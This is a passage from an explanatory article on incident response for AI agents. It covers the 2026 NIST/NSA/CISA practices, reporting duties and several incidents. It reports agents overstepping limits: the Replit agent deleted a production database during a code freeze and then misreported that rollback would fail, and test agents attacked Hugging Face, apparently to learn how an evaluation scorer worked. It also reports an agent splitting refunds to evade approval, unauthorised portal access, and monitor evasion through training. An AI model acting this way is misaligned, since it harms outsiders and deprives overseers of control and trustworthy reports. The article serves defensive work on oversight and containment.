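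| Restore a changed record | A separate program | Only if it has a clean copy and no later change depends on the record |
| Add a preventive rule | A model proposes; a person approves | A bad rule could block honest customers |
| Choose a compensation for an unusual case | A person | Customers may disagree about what is fair |
| Decide that the agent is clean and restore its permissions | A person, using independent tests | A compromised agent can't vouch for itself |

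A monitor may also impose a preventive rule during an attack, as long as the rule only removes permissions and expires unless an employee renews it. An automatic repair should never give the agent more access than it had before the failure. If a repair needs broader access, an employee should carry it out with a separate login, so a deceived agent never holds the extra permissions.

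## Response plans and how they fared in real incidents

As well as dividing up recovery decisions, a response plan should cover what triggers a stop, what evidence employees should save and whom they should tell. The US government's most detailed advice on these points is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), a set of ten voluntary practices that NIST, NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published on 16 October.

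"Super intelligence", or SI, here means artificial intelligence, not a machine that outperforms every human. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, a recent executive order directs federal agencies to use the new term instead of "artificial intelligence" in official communications. The shop's support agent would count as an "SI agent".

However, the practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. The agencies say only that they "may also apply" to deployers. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* quotes CISA as particularly concerned about unreleased agents with "reduced safeguards". Developers sometimes switch off safeguards to test what a model can do, so a test agent may be more dangerous than the version a shop later buys.

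### The ten practices

| Stage | Practice | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls | Narrow access, single-use machines, network allowlists, a fast way to stop agents |
| Prepare | 2. Organisational readiness | Severity scores, drills, outside auditors, a channel for reports from outsiders |
| Detect | 3. Monitoring for unexpected activity | Watching the model, harness, host computer and network; placing decoys |
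| Detect | 4. Securing the monitors | Attacking them in tests; keeping agents away from logs |
| Respond | 5. Evidence | Saving model weights, environments, logs and rejected tool calls |
| Respond | 6. Shutdown | Stopping affected runs, pausing similar agents, revoking credentials |
| Recover | 7. Checks before a restart | Rebuilding from verified versions; testing every control |
| Report | 8. Affected parties | Sharing timelines and transcripts with them |
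| Report | 9. Government | Meeting legal duties; volunteering information about incidents and near-misses |
| Report | 10. The public | Publishing details as early as feasible, where appropriate |

A careful organization would already have much of this in place. The agencies go further by telling developers to expect agents to frequently find and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities. They also want developers to restrict any way an agent could copy its model's weights or run a model without monitoring. Stopping the original agent would not end an incident if a copy were running elsewhere.

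National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, a summary by lawyers, covers the later stages in more detail. It recommends that investigators have people verify the key facts and cross-check them with models from a different family, since a closely related model may make the same mistakes. It also recommends examining similar agents, which may have taken part or have the same faulty control.

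Before restarting, the developer should show that the strengthened controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying the agent's actions. It should also record who decided to restart and what risk remains.

Recovering from an incident during training can itself change how the model behaves, a problem the shop doesn't have. Training strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score. If the unauthorised actions earned one, continuing from a checkpoint saved afterwards may preserve them. If the developer penalises only the runs in which a monitor caught an agent, training may favour behaviour that the monitor misses. The agencies therefore call for "training-safe recovery", which neither reinforces the behaviour that led to the incident nor makes later misconduct harder to detect.

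The lawyers' summary predicts that courts and insurers will use the voluntary practices as a benchmark for reasonable conduct. It also points out that sharing timelines and transcripts, as the agencies want, conflicts with preserving legal privilege, which can keep documents out of court. To preserve privilege, the lawyers advise having a lawyer direct investigations where appropriate. A company that waits until an incident to have its lawyers resolve this conflict will probably inform the victims late.

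### What counts as a control incident

The practices cover what the agencies call an "SI control incident", in which one or more agents take significant, uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. These may be explicit or implicit, but they must be meant to define the agent's task or ensure human oversight. A near-miss is an event that fell short of an incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

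An action doesn't count as uninstructed if an attacker directed it. The agencies give prompt injection and deliberately backdoored models as examples. Applied to the support agent, the definitions might work like this:

| Event | Likely classification | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The agent splits a €240 refund into two requests to stay under the approval limit | Control incident, if significant | Nobody told it to, and it defeated a form of human oversight |
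| The agent tries to refund a stranger's order unprompted, and the policy engine refuses | Near-miss | One missing rule would have let the refund through |
| The agent repeats a €60 refund after a lost confirmation | Probably neither | The error is small and the agent got round no control |
| A planted paragraph makes the agent email out customers' addresses | Cybersecurity incident | An attacker directed it |

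The agencies explain that in a cybersecurity incident a system or its information is the target, whereas in a control incident the AI system is the source. One event can be both, such as when an agent breaks into another company's computers unprompted. Some control incidents, such as an unauthorised payment, have nothing to do with hacking.

Responders often learn the cause of an incident last, so an organisation needs one procedure for stopping the agent and saving evidence, whether an attacker was involved or the agent exceeded its task by itself. It can classify the event afterwards, when it decides which reports to send. There is still a good case for separating the two kinds of incident, because organisations already have guidance for dealing with attackers but very little for agents that exceed their tasks by themselves.

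### Third parties and identity logs

In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, the chief operating officer of Mitiga, a security vendor, criticises the exclusion of attacks, among other things. He counts roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised actions during training or evaluation that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October 2026. About half of these incidents reached an outside party. By his own tally, the true number of incidents is probably over 80. None of the victims he lists was training or evaluating an agent when it was affected, so none belongs to the practices' main audience.

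He also objects that the four monitoring layers leave out identity, meaning the accounts, tokens and access grants through which a deployed agent acts. Suppose a supplier's purchasing agent logs in to the shop's wholesale site and cancels other buyers' orders. The shop can't see the agent's prompt or tool calls, which are in the supplier's harness, but it has its own record, which the agent can't edit, of which account logged in, what permissions it had and what it changed.

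The criticism of the monitoring layers is sound, but the complaint about victims is only partly fair. Under the practices, developers should open a channel for reports from affected third parties, notify those parties and revoke any credentials an agent accessed. The practices include little guidance on what victims themselves should do. The critic has a commercial interest in persuading companies to monitor more of their systems, but the purchasing example doesn't depend on buying anything, because most online services already record logins.

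### What agents change in ordinary incident response

The practices build on NIST's general guide, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (SP 800-61r3; Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), which treats incident response as part of managing security risk all year round. Before an incident, an organisation governs its security programme, identifies its systems and risks, and protects those systems. When an incident happens, the organisation detects it, responds and recovers.

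That sequence still makes sense for agents, but some of the steps work differently. In May 2026 more than 400 people from government, industry, universities and other groups discussed the differences at a workshop. NIST's bulletin *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2 November 2026) announced the resulting report, IR 8621.

In an ordinary intrusion, responders often contain the damage by disconnecting the infected computer. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports the workshop's finding that this may not stop an agent that can use many tools and connected services. Participants therefore wanted containment based on authorization, in which responders find everything that acts with the agent's permissions, including sub-agents and scheduled jobs, and revoke those permissions.

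Network and login monitoring may miss a prompt injection or a change in a model's behaviour, because every connection can look normal. Participants proposed recording more of the agent's reasoning and execution. These records would help investigators, but they would have to be checked against the tool log, as with any model's explanation of itself.

Japan AISI similarly argues that existing frameworks, including SP 800-61, don't adequately cover decisions whose reasons nobody can observe or abnormal behaviour that nobody can control. Its own framework therefore assesses how well an operator can see what an AI system is doing and how well they can contain it.

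NIST plans to revise its guide. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, the agency is considering a Part A for cybersecurity incidents involving AI and possibly a Part B for misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. The planted "audit" request would come under Part A and the double refund under Part B. IR 8621 is a workshop report that collects participants' views and doesn't test procedures, so it is better evidence of where responders expect trouble than of which remedies work.

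### Who may stop an agent and who may restart it

Under Nelson and colleagues' general guide, an organisation's leaders may hold the authority to take drastic steps such as shutting down a critical service. That works when they have hours of warning, but participants in the NIST workshop warned that agent failures may unfold faster than people can respond. Attacks that use AI raise the same concern. Eddy (2026) reports in *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions* that in December CISA issued guidance for government agencies and critical infrastructure facing such attacks.

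The October practices leave much of the work of stopping agents to software. An operator writes a policy that matches defined events to responses, then builds the means to enforce it automatically. The events include unintended activity, a failed control, and a monitor that goes down or is tampered with. When one occurs, software shuts down the affected runs and pauses similar agents. Leaders have their say in advance, by approving the policy.

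Restarting requires more authority than stopping. The agencies advise organisations to start or resume training runs, evaluations and deployments only when senior leadership is satisfied with the risk. One assessment can cover several runs.

This arrangement puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to run the agent. If a monitor wrongly stops the support agent for an hour, the shop loses some work and customers wait, but if a manager wrongly restarts a compromised agent, the attacker may get the customer list. Developers also have an incentive to resume quickly, because a paused training run leaves expensive computers idle. An engineer responsible for the schedule is therefore a poor choice to approve the restart alone.

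### Who has to be told

NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) separates two activities that people often call "reporting." Incident reporting is a formal notice to a designated government authority. Information sharing is a continuing exchange among developers, researchers, governments and civil society, so that others can prevent the same problem. A developer can do one well and neglect the other, and neither necessarily informs the victim.

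Under the October practices, an operator notifies everyone whose systems an agent compromised or exploited, including those used only as a route to another target. The operator also meets its legal duties to report to CISA and law enforcement, and can then voluntarily send details of control incidents and near-misses to specialist centres at NIST and NSA. These reports should focus on what the agent did without permission and why, not just on which systems it broke into.

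As of November 2026, few US organisations had a general duty to tell CISA about a cyber incident. MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026) explains the position:

| Organisation | Duty to report to CISA |
|---|---|
| Federal civilian agencies | Existing rules require it |
| Critical infrastructure organisations covered by a 2022 law | Generally within 72 hours for substantial incidents and 24 hours for ransom payments, once the final rule takes effect; it was still under White House review on 11 November |
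| Others | CISA encourages voluntary reports |

Other laws and contracts may add duties. The Vanguard USA reports that a Senate bill would give large suppliers of AI to the Pentagon 72 hours to report security incidents. If the shop is in the European Union, data protection law generally requires it to notify the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of a personal data breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. It must also tell the people affected if the risk to them is high. The email containing customers' addresses could trigger both duties, however US agencies classify the incident.

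If a supplier's breach exposes the support agent's credentials, the shop may learn of it only if the supplier reports it. Participants in the NIST workshop wanted stronger contract terms on incident notification and vendors' responsibilities. The shop's contract could require the supplier to give notice within 24 hours, including the affected credentials and times, so that the shop can revoke access before the supplier finishes investigating.

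### A production database deleted by a coding agent

The October practices came too late to be tested in the best-known incidents, but those incidents can still indicate which practices matter most. One of the earliest occurred in July 2025, when Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software companies, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. According to his public posts, he had declared a code freeze and told the agent to make no more changes without permission. The agent then deleted the application's production database, the live copy of its data, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies.

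- **Detection:** Lemkin discovered the loss himself, and the agent confirmed the deletion when he questioned it.
- **Containment:** The deletion was already complete, so stopping the agent could only prevent further damage.
- **Repair:** The agent told Lemkin that a rollback could not restore the database. He tried one anyway, and it worked.
- **Notification:** The victim was also the agent's user, so he knew before the company did. He described the incident publicly, and Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded within days with an apology and a promise of a refund and an investigation.

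The system lacked a barrier between the agent and the production data. The code freeze was only an instruction in the prompt, and the agent still had permission to delete the database. Masad announced that Replit had begun automatically separating development databases from production ones. He also promised a mode in which users could plan with the agent without letting it change anything.

The damage was limited because the backup worked, though rollback couldn't return the time Lemkin had spent on the incident. The damage could have been much worse if he had believed the agent's false statement and started rebuilding the data by hand. Responders should therefore test a restore with the backup system and treat the agent's opinion about it as unverified.

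These accounts come from a customer and a supplier in a public dispute, but they agree on the main facts. The case would probably count as a control incident under the later definition, because the agent crossed an explicit limit and no attacker was involved.

### The Hugging Face breach

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face came from a test of hacking abilities with reduced safeguards, so it says little about how often released agents would behave this way. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), an independent investigation by the evaluation group METR and press reports give these dates:

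| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 11–13 July | OpenAI's test agents attack Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its own agents were probably responsible and moves to contain them |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces that it has paused some training of its latest models for two weeks |
| 26 August | OpenAI, METR and the research group Redwood publish reports |
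| 28 August | OpenAI resumes its largest planned training run, which it had kept on hold |

The victim disclosed the attack four days before the operator traced it to its own agents. METR found that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack. Limiting communication between agents and setting an alarm for unexpected traffic might have exposed the problem much earlier. The October practices recommend confining agents to intended channels.

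Separation between runs and limits on outgoing requests, the two controls that Fernandes and colleagues identified, were missing. Developers should strengthen these external controls before switching off a model's safeguards for a test.

Hugging Face detected the attack itself and raised the alarm without knowing whose agents were involved. Enough evidence survived for METR to count the messages and examine the agents' reasoning. METR concluded that the attack seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the evaluation's scorer worked, not at stealing the answers. The same scoring method could therefore encourage similar behaviour in the next test, even if OpenAI had repaired every machine.

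OpenAI and Hugging Face could replace exposed credentials and rebuild affected systems, but they couldn't take back any confidential information the agents had already read or recover the time Hugging Face's staff spent dealing with the attack. As a broad form of containment, OpenAI paused both the agents involved and training that might repeat the problem. The agencies' advice to pause similar agents would lead to the same kind of response, though it would be better not to wait a week.

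### The Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent accessed a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, which the government agency Services Australia runs. OpenAI notified Australia 84 days later, on 10 September. TechRadar reports the same interval and lists the portal among the outside systems affected by agents in training or evaluation, so this was not a deployed agent. Test agents often have reduced safeguards, but that doesn't prove this one did.

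During the 84-day gap, OpenAI had to notice that one of its agents had reached the portal and then tell the Australian authorities. If noticing took most of that time, the remedy is better monitoring of outgoing connections, but if OpenAI knew within a week, it is a rule about who sends the notice and by when. An incident report should date each step so that readers can tell which one caused the delay.

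A network allowlist limited to the sites a task needed would normally have kept the agent off a government health portal. For tasks that require the open web, the operator could block logins to government and medical sites, or raise an alarm when an agent attempts one. Neither measure would depend on the agent understanding that it had left its task.

OpenAI eventually notified Australia, and someone could still date the access almost three months later, which suggests that useful records had survived. But Services Australia had no warning from OpenAI until 10 September, so it lost time it could have spent checking its logs, replacing credentials and working out whether anyone's information was at risk. If the AI agent saw personal information, no later repair could undo that exposure.

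### Delays measured in months

Other disclosures involved similar delays. These figures mark different end points, so they don't rank the companies:

| Incident in 2026 | What took time | Delay |
|---|---|---:|
| Hugging Face breach | OpenAI linked the attack to its agents | 7–9 days |
| False tip sent to Philadelphia police by an Anthropic model | Anthropic detected it | 72 days |
| Medicare portal | OpenAI notified Australia | 84 days |
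| Gemini breach in May | Google confirmed it | About four months |

The last three figures come from the Mitiga executive's article. They are probably worse than usual, because incidents that operators stop within minutes rarely become news. Even so, they far exceed the five minutes that the shop's containment calculation allowed for detection. A limit on calls per minute gives little protection if an incident goes undetected for 72 days.

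A plausible common cause of the delays is that the harm fell on outsiders. An operator notices quickly when an agent damages something the operator uses, as Lemkin did with his database. When an agent harms an outsider, the operator's systems may keep running normally, and the outsider may not know that an agent was involved. Philadelphia police would have had no obvious reason to contact Anthropic about a false tip. A public address for reports helps only if victims can identify the operator, so agents that contact outsiders should also identify their operator.

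Short reporting deadlines don't solve this problem. Under the pending US rule, the 72-hour deadline would run from when an organisation reasonably believes an incident has occurred. An operator that discovered an intrusion on day 80 and reported it on day 83 would meet the deadline. A regulator that wants faster warnings would have to set standards for monitoring as well as reporting.

Potential victims can protect themselves by keeping their logs longer. If a company deletes access records after 60 days and is notified of an intrusion 84 days after it happened, the records from that day are already gone. If it kept records for 90 days, it would have six days left to save them. Notice that came four months late would be too late even then, so a company that holds sensitive data should keep its login and access records for at least six months.
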